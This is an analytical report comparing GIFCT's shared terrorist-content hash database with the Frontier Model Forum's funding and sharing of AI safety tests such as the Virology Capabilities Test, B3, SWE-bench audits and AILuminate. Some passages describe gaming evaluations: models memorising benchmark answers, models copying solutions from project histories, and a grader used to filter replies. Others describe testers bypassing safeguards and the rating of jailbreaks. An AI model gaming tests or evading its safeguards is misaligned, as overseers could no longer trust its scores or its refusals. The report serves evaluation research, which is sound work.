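There are between five and six hashes for each distinct item, so the number of hashes is a poor measure of how much terrorist material the companies have found. In 2024, the number of distinct items rose by 38,000, while the number of hashes fell slightly because members reviewed old entries and removed some that they no longer needed.

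GIFCT lists 24 companies that use the database or are connecting to it. Some members therefore take part in GIFCT without contributing to or searching its best-known resource.

### The "content cartel" argument

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) made the most developed case against this kind of cooperation in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, just as GIFCT was becoming independent. She uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight, and she is concerned about how such arrangements spread. Companies first shared hashes of child abuse images, which almost everyone agrees should be removed. In early 2016 they hesitated to do the same for terrorism, a label that some governments use against their opponents. European legislators were threatening them with new laws after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, and by the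 end of the year the companies had announced the database. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech.

Each extension gained credibility from the previous one, although the new category was harder to define. Douek thinks joint action can also make a contested judgement look like a technical fact. If one company decides to remove a video and nine others follow, the public may suppose that all ten considered it separately.

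Douek still wants platforms to cooperate. One of her examples is JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by a young Polish man on his own. ISIS supporters had begun to use it, and he could not moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic content, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to find the propaganda. Without shared tools, Douek argues, small sites may remove too much or do nothing, and extremists can move to whichever service has the weakest defences.

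Douek finds cooperation easiest to defend when the content is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when small companies could not afford to build their own detection tools. She thinks footage like the Christchurch video might qualify. For legal content that people reasonably disagree about, in which she includes the "glorification of terrorism," she wants each company to decide openly and independently.

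About seven in ten hashes had the glorification label in the 2024 figures, so her objection would apply to most of the database. GIFCT says its criteria select severe material on which members strongly agree. Both descriptions could be true, because the same label would fit an ISIS execution video and an admiring post about a militant whom some governments regard as a freedom fighter. Only someone with access to the underlying files would know how much of each the database contains.

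### Errors that travel

If one platform wrongly classifies a picture as terrorist content, a shared database makes it more likely that others will remove it too. Douek's examples show that such mistakes happen, even in categories simpler than terrorist content. In 2008 a British child protection organisation put a rock album's cover on its blocklist, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit Wikipedia. In 2019 a French police unit asked the Internet Archive to take down more than 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a page of out-of-copyright books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. YouTube has deleted over 100,000 videos that a civil society group had gathered as evidence of abuses in Syria. Douek doesn't trace any of these errors to GIFCT's database, so they don't show how often such errors occur there.

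GIFCT replies that each member judges a match under its own rules. That answer holds only if members look at the content they have matched. Douek expects most small companies to lack the time. Allison-Hope and colleagues heard the same fear from civil society, but people who knew how small companies work told them that these companies often review content by hand because they have no automated moderation. Neither side reports how many matches a person checks.

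BSR recommended that, ideally, two employees review each item, with a senior colleague's approval, before a company adds its hash, and that every company using the database for moderation have an adequate appeals process. Governments could not add hashes directly in 2021, and BSR wanted that restriction to remain. It also recommended that an entry be labeled if a company accepted it at a government's suggestion, and that GIFCT publish the number of such requests.

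GIFCT requires its members to have an appeals process, but a user who wins an appeal on one platform may face the same removal on the next. Douek proposed that a successful challenge should feed back into the shared system. The feedback function makes this possible if the first platform records its disagreement, but users cannot record it themselves because they have no access to the database.

### Outside scrutiny and the power of large firms

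Only member companies can search the database. Almost everyone BSR consulted favoured a third-party review, and they disagreed mainly about how to do it. The reviewer would learn nothing from the hashes alone, and GIFCT does not hold the original files. The companies that hold them may delete them after a set period, and hosting terrorist content is illegal in many countries.

GIFCT has responded with reviews, but none has been an outside audit of the database's contents. In 2022 it examined a sample of hashes for quality and reliability. In 2024 researchers from START, an American academic consortium that studies terrorism, led a working group with member companies and six government and civil society organisations. They reported on the inclusion criteria, how members use the database and how effective it is, and GIFCT promised to implement recommendations on transparency and accuracy during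 2025.

BSR's assessment covered mainly GIFCT's future policies and left out the conduct of individual members, so it was not an audit either. GIFCT paid for it, although BSR kept editorial control, and BSR has since worked with GIFCT on training and on human rights reviews of other companies. Even so, BSR criticized GIFCT's governance directly.

A few large companies supplied most of the hashes in 2021, and stakeholders worried that these companies would spread their moderation rules across the rest of the internet. Larger firms told BSR that they treated the database mainly as a source of tips to supplement their own much bigger systems. Smaller firms relied on it far more heavily, so the companies with the most influence over its contents depended on it least. Members can choose to use only certain categories of hashes, which gives a small company some control, but only over which of the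 others' contributions it uses.

BSR concluded that a board of four founders was not sustainable and advised GIFCT to consider, within two years, giving votes to people from outside the industry. GIFCT presents the election of Discord and Twitch to the board as its response to the assessment. The new seats give the wider membership a say in the board's decisions, but people from outside the industry still cannot vote.

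Other critics complain that GIFCT asks too little of its members. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* objects that a match only alerts a platform that it has the material, and that GIFCT neither enforces removal nor sets a deadline for it. Companies can then cite their membership as proof that they act responsibly. New Public also noted that many services would never join, and named the video host Streamable, which joined in 2024, as a weak point. Requiring members to remove every match within an hour would satisfy New Public's complaint about enforcement, but it would also spread errors faster, which is what Douek fears.

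### Activity and effect

GIFCT's reports show that its membership has grown, that members have added distinct items to the database, and that it activated its incident procedure more often in 2025 than the year before. These measures of activity don't show whether fewer people see terrorist content as a result. Douek made this point about GIFCT's first transparency report in 2019, which ran to about 1,500 words and used the number of hashes as its main measure. That measure rewards companies for adding entries even if they are inaccurate or unused.

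Later reports are much longer and describe labels, feedback and removals from the database. The 2024 report still does not say how many matches members found, how many posts they removed because of a match or how many people saw those posts before they were removed. GIFCT requires every member to publish its own transparency report, but that rule does not require members to report removals prompted by GIFCT separately.

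Most of the available evidence of GIFCT's effect is testimony. Small companies told BSR that the database greatly increased the amount of content they removed. Twitch says the incident framework helped it act faster. Douek reports that GIFCT received credit for keeping the livestream of an October 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, from going viral, but notes that outsiders could not check the companies' claims. Facebook's figures for its first day of removals after Christchurch were more precise, but they covered only one platform.

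Even a count of removals would not show how much hash sharing helps, because the count would also rise if extremists posted more or platforms made more mistakes. To estimate the effect of sharing, GIFCT would need to know how often a member caught a post only because another company had supplied the hash, and how many views the post had by then. Independent researchers could search for known videos on members' sites and on similar sites outside GIFCT, much as the Counter Extremism Project searched YouTube in 2018, and repeat the search after a company joins. In 2021, BSR suggested a more modest first step, in which GIFCT would publish the number of items companies had taken down after each activation of the full protocol. The 2024 report instead gives the number of hashes added for each attack.

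## The Frontier Model Forum and the test sets it helped fund, 2023–2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. Microsoft and Google's YouTube had also been among the founders of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), and the FMF had a similar structure. The FMF's annual report does not mention GIFCT, and the similarity alone does not show that the founders copied it.

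In their joint statement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies promise to benefit the wider field by "advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks" and by developing a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. They also say the FMF's research should enable independent, standardised evaluations. A company can advance a benchmark by writing one, paying someone else to write one, or using one, so the founders left open whether the FMF would produce a test of its own. Anthropic's copy of the statement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), also says that an advisory board would help guide the FMF's strategy, and invites other frontier developers to take part.

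### Members, board and budget

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership. A company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. The first condition excludes nearly every company that uses AI and most that build it, whereas GIFCT could admit a text-sharing site run by one man.

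Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, according to the dated announcements in its *Publications*. The annual report shows a board of six, with one director from each member company and nobody from outside the industry. Four of the six have job titles in policy or global affairs, and Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer. The report does not mention the advisory board that the founders promised in 2023, so the FMF appears to have less outside involvement in its governance than GIFCT, whose advisory committee chair attends board meetings.

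In October 2023, the founders announced the FMF's first executive director, Chris Meserole (PulseAugur, *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*).

The FMF had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, roughly what GIFCT receives from its members. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one of those years and 61% in the other. If the FMF spent no more than it received, it had at most $1.83 million for programmes in 2025. That would pay for about three test sets as expensive as GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, with nothing left for the working groups and publications that make up most of the FMF's activity.

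### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum supports test sets mainly through a separate fund, the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. It started with commitments of more than $10 million, and the annual report now describes it as a $12 million initiative. Amazon and Meta are not among the listed supporters.

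In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients working on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI models. In the second round, it received more than 100 proposals and funded 11 of them with a total of over $5.2 million. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to about $470,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists five second-round projects with evaluation or benchmarks in their titles. One, at Morgan State University, compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Another, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests AI agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

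The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. The director's letter in the annual report gives a total of more than $10 million, and the report does not explain the difference. The FMF plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the FMF took over the fund. Some grantees also test the member companies' models. If they want another grant, they now have to apply to an association whose board consists of the companies they may need to criticise.

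There is no sign so far that this has silenced anyone. SecureBio, which won grants in both rounds, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, after the FMF had taken over. SecureBio found that harmless-sounding requests could sometimes weaken the model's refusals, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern. One critical report is reassuring, but outsiders cannot see which criticisms an evaluator leaves out.

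### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Its 322 questions cover practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory, and many include original photographs or microscope images.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that 57 virologists helped create the test, and that many questions came from obscure problems in their own experiments. The developers wanted questions that a web search would not easily answer. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned by doing the work and seldom written down. Virologists with doctorates also checked the questions. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material, so the test covers methods useful for legitimate research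 that could also help someone with bad intentions.

Each question comes with several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Suppose the earlier question about the blank gel listed five possible causes, of which only the stain and the electric current were correct. A model would score zero if it chose only the stain, or if it chose the stain, the current and a bad sample.

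Each question in the 2026 version of the test has four to ten statements. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its probability of answering a *k*-statement question correctly is *pᵏ*.

| Chance of judging one statement correctly | Question with 4 statements | Question with 10 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
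| 90% | 66% | 35% |

Someone who judges about four in five statements about virology correctly could therefore score only 22%.

Virology experts averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties that they had not helped to write or review, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on questions that matched their expertise (AI Frontiers puts it in the 95th percentile). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat 53% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the 75th percentile.

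Matching the questions to the experts makes the comparison fairer than asking every virologist about every virus. It also means each expert answered only part of the test, so an expert's individual score is less certain than a model's.

### Scores since 2025

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the VCT questions without images rose more than fourfold over that period. Scores have since risen more slowly. TakeOverBench's page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks published scores, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

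In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than any other model the organisation had tried. It outperformed every human expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier.

SecureBio released a revised version, VCT-V2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, 43 fewer than the original, and 107 of them need no image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on those 107 questions for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

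| Model | Questions | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | original, all 322 | 43.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | original, all 322 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Kimi K3 | revised, 107 without images | 50.5% | Reflection AI |
| Beam | revised, 107 without images | 52% | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | revised, 107 without images | 56.4% | Reflection AI |

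GPT-5.5 and Beam, Reflection AI's own model, both scored 52%, but they took different versions of the test, so the scores don't show that they know the same amount of virology. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times on the whole original test, including images. Reflection AI ran Beam three times on about two-fifths of a different edition.

Reflection AI also found a small fault in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's shared testing software. Inspect's prompt tells models to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a placeholder that begins with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and Inspect then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring.

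Refusals distort the scores more. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a similar test on human pathogens, which SecureBio's report also covers. Its score on the few questions it answered was very high, but those may have been the easier ones. Reflection AI counts a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer and does not report refusals separately, so a low score could reflect refusals or a lack of knowledge.

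### Who uses the virology test

The Frontier Model Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety can obtain the questions. Its report does not say how many have done so or who decides which applicants qualify.

TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, as saying that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". TakeOverBench chose to track the test because this sharing made it the nearest thing to a standard agreed among developers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and turned off its filter for biological content. Reflection AI, which is not among the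 six companies on the FMF's board, has also published results, so the test has spread beyond the FMF's members.

The Center for AI Safety says the original VCT paper led another developer, Elon Musk's xAI, to add safeguards to its systems. Most safety tests have no documented effect this direct, although the claim comes from one of the test's creators.

### What a high score means

The VCT's developers think that a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments at expert level is itself a dangerous technology. The AI Frontiers article argues that the risk of a deliberate epidemic has stayed low partly because few people have the necessary skills. If hundreds of millions of people could get expert help from a chatbot, even a small share with bad intentions would matter. The article recommends that companies block such help by default and remove the restriction for researchers who can show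 a legitimate need.

This argument depends on how much a correct answer helps someone who lacks laboratory training. Reflection AI stresses that the VCT does not directly measure successful laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance. A novice may not know what to ask, or may be unable to follow good advice. Anthropic makes the related point that models with expert-level knowledge still could not do science on their own at an expert's level.

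Both companies are right about the limits of the test. But AI Frontiers has a good objection to developers raising their thresholds in response, which is that some had begun to set the level of concern so high that a real virologist, who certainly could do harm, would count as harmless. Once every leading model outscores the experts, developers can no longer take reassurance from the VCT and need a different kind of test to decide whether the danger is real.

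Developers that use the same test still choose their own thresholds. Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, but Reflection AI rated its effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited" and released it as an open-weight model. The company compared Beam with other downloadable models and considered several more tests, so its decision did not rest on the VCT. A developer that accepted AI Frontiers' argument could have withheld the model because of the same score.

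The VCT has at least stayed difficult for models longer than most similar tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most published multiple-choice biorisk tests, and named the VCT as an exception. The strict scoring probably helped, because a model has to be right about almost every statement to score close to 100%.

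### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The fund also paid for a very different test, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3. Nemesys Insights, an American research company, built it after concluding that existing tests gave only a partial picture of the risk. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that earlier tests mostly check whether a model gives the right answer. They want to know whether a model helps a malicious person more than a search engine would. They also think earlier tests neglect the differences between skilled and unskilled attackers, and the parts of an attack that don't involve biology.

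The team divided a hypothetical attack into nine broad categories, then into smaller elements, tasks and queries. It wrote prompts from these and checked that ordinary web searches could not easily answer them. Some require information that may not be online at all. Others would take a person hours of searching or require further analysis. The finished set has 1,010 prompts.

B3 has no reference answers. Models can reply at any length, and human experts judge the replies. Leaving out the answers makes the test less hazardous to store, and Ackerman and colleagues add that it also prevents models from learning them from the internet. Relying on experts to judge the replies makes every run expensive.

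For the pilot, the team tested one open-source model, which it did not name because the results might attract people who wanted to misuse it. The team tried to get past the model's safeguards to collect as many answers as possible, and the model refused only about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations then assessed 942 replies. Each specialist read between 200 and 400 of them, so each reply had between three and six readers on average.

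They rated accuracy, completeness and danger to the public on scales from 0 to 10. For each reply, the team discarded outlying ratings and took the median of the rest. A cautious user of the test might worry about a reply that scored 6 or more, and a more tolerant user about one that scored 8 or more.

| Rating | Average | Replies at 6 or above | Replies at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.3 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
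| Completeness | 4.8 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger to the public | 3.4 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually accurate but left a great deal out. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that it posed a relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ by the stricter standard and A− by the more tolerant one. A test that only counted right answers would have shown the high accuracy but not the omissions, so this design adds something that the VCT lacks.

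The grades deserve less confidence. One of their three components is the share of replies that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. The paper gives this share as 47.6% overall at the lower threshold, but between 75.9% and 94.4% in each of the nine categories. An overall share cannot be lower than the share in every category, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

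The formula for the combined risk score has a similar problem. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the paper multiplies two terms:

(5 × danger) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)

With the average ratings, the printed formula multiplies two terms of about 17 each, giving nearly 300. The reported average is 33, and the threshold for concern is 55. Adding the terms instead gives about 34.5, on a scale that runs to 100. The team probably added them and printed the formula incorrectly. A developer that followed the printed version would get very different results, a serious problem for a test that other organisations are supposed to run.

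The paper also suggests that developers could train their models on the B3 prompts that produced the most dangerous replies, and could run B3 before each release to decide whether to go ahead. If a developer used the same prompts for both, a better score would be weak evidence that its model had become safer.

Sharing B3 would save less money than sharing the VCT. A computer can mark the VCT in moments, but each developer that runs B3 needs its own panel of scarce experts for every model. Two panels may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Ackerman and colleagues argue that B3 is still far cheaper than red teaming, in which specialists attack a model freely to see what it will do.

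The Frontier Model Forum had not released B3 when it wrote its annual report, which covers events up to November 2025. The Forum described the prompts and software as forthcoming, subject to a review of whether they would be an information hazard.

### What the Forum has published itself

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, comments to governments and other material, but no test sets. This collection of guidance is the closest thing to the public library that the founders promised.

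Some of that guidance concerns shared definitions, which developers need before they can compare tests. Two briefs from December 2024 classify safety evaluations, one of them for biology. In May 2025 the FMF described an emerging consensus on the level of biological ability at which a developer should consider further tests or stronger safeguards. Another brief proposes tiers for deciding how widely to share biological test results. For this work, the FMF drew on meetings held every two months between its members and outside biosafety experts.

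The promise to advance benchmarks has mostly led to grants. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights wrote the two test sets, and the FMF's founders helped pay for them. The FMF has also helped distribute the VCT, if the system card that TakeOverBench quotes is accurate. Members have built some datasets under their March 2025 information-sharing agreement, but these are for one another rather than the public.

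As an outside specialist, SecureBio can employ virologists full-time and run the same test on models from every company, including some that do not belong to the FMF. A test written by the six members might have been easier for them to pass. But paying an outside group leaves the FMF with little control over how developers run the test or what they publish. GIFCT manages its own database and can at least count the hashes in it. The FMF's annual report has no comparable figure for the VCT, such as the number of developers that ran it before releasing a model.

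In late 2026 the FMF moved closer to a common measuring tool. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An assessor scores each technique on how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework. There was no statement from Meta, the sixth company on the board in the last annual report.

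The framework contains no test questions, so a company can use it without showing anyone the jailbreaks it has found. Its value depends on whether two companies would give the same jailbreak the same rating. The FMF has not yet shown that they would, but it plans to test this and has asked for public comments by 21 December 2026.

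## Why evaluations are harder to share than file hashes

Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) share millions of hashes, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not published a test set of its own. The two bodies differ in age and purpose, and evaluations are also very different from hashes.

| | File hash | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal its content? | No. Nobody can practically rebuild the picture from it. | Yes. Anyone who holds the questions can read them. |
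| Does it keep its value once people know it? | Mostly. It still matches the file, although someone can alter the file to avoid a match. | No. A model trained on the questions gets a misleading score. |
| Does it work unchanged in another firm's system? | Yes, if both firms compute hashes in the same way. | Only if the harness, elicitation and grader are the same too. |
| Is there an agreed right answer? | Yes on whether two files match, but not always on whether to remove them. | Sometimes. Reference answers can be wrong, and experts may disagree about open-ended replies. |

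Developers and testing bodies have tried to fix each of these problems, but some of the fixes conflict. For example, keeping a test's questions secret also makes its mistakes harder to find.

### Leaked questions and inflated scores

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 65% of the 100 questions in the laboratory troubleshooting test without having seen them, but its training data contained 30 of them with their answers. It gets those 30 right from memory and about 45 of the other 70 by solving them. Its score is about 75, right at the developer's threshold, although its real ability is ten points lower.

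A model that can solve a share *p* of the questions unaided and has memorised a share *m* scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. Weak models gain the most from memorisation, so contamination also makes models look more alike than they are. With 30% of the questions memorised, a model that can solve 20% unaided scores 44%, while one that can solve 90% scores 93%.

Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test. On a test of dangerous abilities, a contaminated model looks more dangerous, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. On a test of refusals, a model may have learned to refuse the exact requests in the test while still answering similar ones, so it looks safer than it is, which is the worse mistake.

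The best evidence of contamination comes from coding tests, because outsiders can read and audit them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model must write a fix that passes automatic checks hidden from it. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and treats progress in such abilities as part of its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model each problem and the correct fix, then let it spend 15 turns trying to draw out what three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash output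 details of one problem and its fix from the problem's identifier alone.

These experiments show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2's results give a rough idea. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The checks for one of them required a setting that the problem never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered this setting from the software's release notes. The 31 problems, out of 500, are worth 6.2 points, while the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well, but memory could easily account for gains as large as those developers were announcing.

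A test can also lose its value without a leak, because models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that tests meant to challenge models for years now last only months. A hash lasts much longer. GIFCT's members can use the hashes of the 2019 Christchurch video for as long as people keep posting copies of it.

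### Mistakes in a common test

OpenAI's audit also found that many of the problems were faulty, even though three software engineers had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI included it in 2024. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them.

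The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a check so narrow that it rejected correct solutions. One check required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so a correct function with another name would have failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the checks tested for features that the description did not ask for.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems in the audit. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole test, and the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit may include more. If a model without inside knowledge cannot pass those 82, it can score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining differences between leading models had little to do with skill.

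Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models, so the same faults affected all of their results. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that test too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

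By then, the pass rate of frontier models on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so without cheating where the checks accepted incomplete fixes. But some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, and the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

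An online post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole test, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This estimate is lower than OpenAI's, probably partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The post's author reported the problems to the test's maintainers and got no reply. Many companies can depend on a shared test that none of them is responsible for repairing.

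A mistaken hash spreads similarly but is easier to catch, because a reviewer can look at the matching upload and see that it is harmless. A developer whose model fails a faulty question may see only that the answer was marked wrong. OpenAI could trace the faults in the coding tests because the problems, checks and solutions were all public, but this had also allowed them to get into the models' training data.

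### Hidden questions and AILuminate

One remedy for contamination is for a neutral body to keep the questions secret and run the test itself. MLCommons, a non-profit with academics and companies on its board, does this with AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots. The test sends requests to a chatbot and measures how often its replies break a written safety standard. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to weapons of mass destruction.

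*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the benchmark, which has 24,000 prompts in English. Half are for practice and half form the official test, with 1,000 prompts in each half for every kind of hazard. MLCommons drew both halves at random from the same pool, so developers can improve their chatbots on the practice prompts and still face an official test of similar difficulty. The three companies that supplied the prompts may not sell them to anyone else.

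MLCommons also keeps spare prompts that it can rotate into the official test. If a chatbot does well on the old prompts and much worse on new ones from the same pool, the old ones have probably leaked.

MLCommons gives inconsistent descriptions of the practice prompts. Ghosh and colleagues write that anyone can download 10% of them and developers can request the rest, but MLCommons calls all 12,000 public on its website. In its guidance for technical users, MLCommons also describes the open demonstration version as a 10% sample of the official test. That would make 1,200 of the hidden prompts public, so this description is probably a mistake.

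The grader is secret too. It consists of several AI models that jointly judge each reply, and people check a small sample of its decisions. A developer with a copy could use it to filter its chatbot's replies, blocking exactly those that would lose marks. The chatbot could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

Most of AILuminate's grades are relative. The test divides a chatbot's rate of unsafe replies by that of a reference system derived from the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference system's rate is 2%, a chatbot with a rate of 1.2% has a ratio of 0.6 and is rated "Good". A rate of 1% or less would be rated "Very Good", and a rate of 6% or more would be rated "Poor".

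The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 12 unsafe replies to the 12,000 official prompts, so errors in the grader matter most here. MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it tends to flag some safe ones. If it wrongly flagged just one safe reply in 500, a perfectly safe chatbot would be recorded as giving 24 unsafe replies and miss the top grade. These errors affect the relative grades less because they also raise the reference system's rate of unsafe replies.

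A test is hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's own servers. The tester has to send the prompts to those servers, and a developer that recorded them could have the entire official test after one run. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways their benchmark could fail. The developer could instead give the tester the model, but it would then have to trust the tester with a valuable trade secret.

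Google DeepMind (2026) announced a possible solution in August. It is working with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the privacy software group OpenMined and the auditing organisation AVERI to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. If this works, neither the developer nor the tester has to reveal its secrets to the other. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and a developer might be less willing to try this with an unreleased flagship.

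AILuminate shows that a hidden test can operate on a large scale. According to MLCommons, the wider family of tests now includes 59,624 prompts and has covered 109 models. But it measures how a chatbot responds to harmful requests, not whether a model has the knowledge to help build a weapon. The first version also uses only single messages, and its imagined users know a few simple tricks but are not expert attackers. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but that every model tested did worse when prompts included attempts to get past its safeguards.

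MLCommons is also closer to the industry than the word "neutral" suggests. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the paper, and one of its three chairs works at Google. The project's sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. But the written rules apply to sponsors too, and a developer that breaks them risks a permanent ban. For instance, a developer may not use its grade to advertise a chatbot whose safety features differ from those of the one MLCommons tested.

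### When a test describes the weapon

A test of dangerous knowledge can be dangerous to publish. Suppose a developer wanted to know whether its model could coach a beginner at opening safes. Experienced safecrackers might write 50 questions, each about a common problem, and include the correct solutions. A thief who got hold of the test would learn which steps matter, where beginners fail and what to do about it, all without needing the model.

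Biological tests have the same problem, with far greater stakes. The Frontier Model Forum sorts tests of hazardous biological knowledge by the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. This structure helps developers check that they have not overlooked anything, but it would help an attacker in the same way. Leaving out the reference answers, as the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark does, removes part of the danger. Results can also be hazardous, because they may show an attacker which model to use.

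In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three levels of disclosure, based on discussions with experts and the views of its member companies.

| Tier | Who receives the information | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
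| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, important suppliers and go-betweens | Full threat models (accounts of who might attack and how), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and a general account of how testers improved the model's performance |
| 3 | Those who need it to protect against the risk, such as the model's developer, its evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, the data used to train it for biology, and private test sets |

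Some information can move between tiers depending on the result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but the Frontier Model Forum advises against this if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. It makes an exception for models that are already public, because outside experts may be able to help. Details of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

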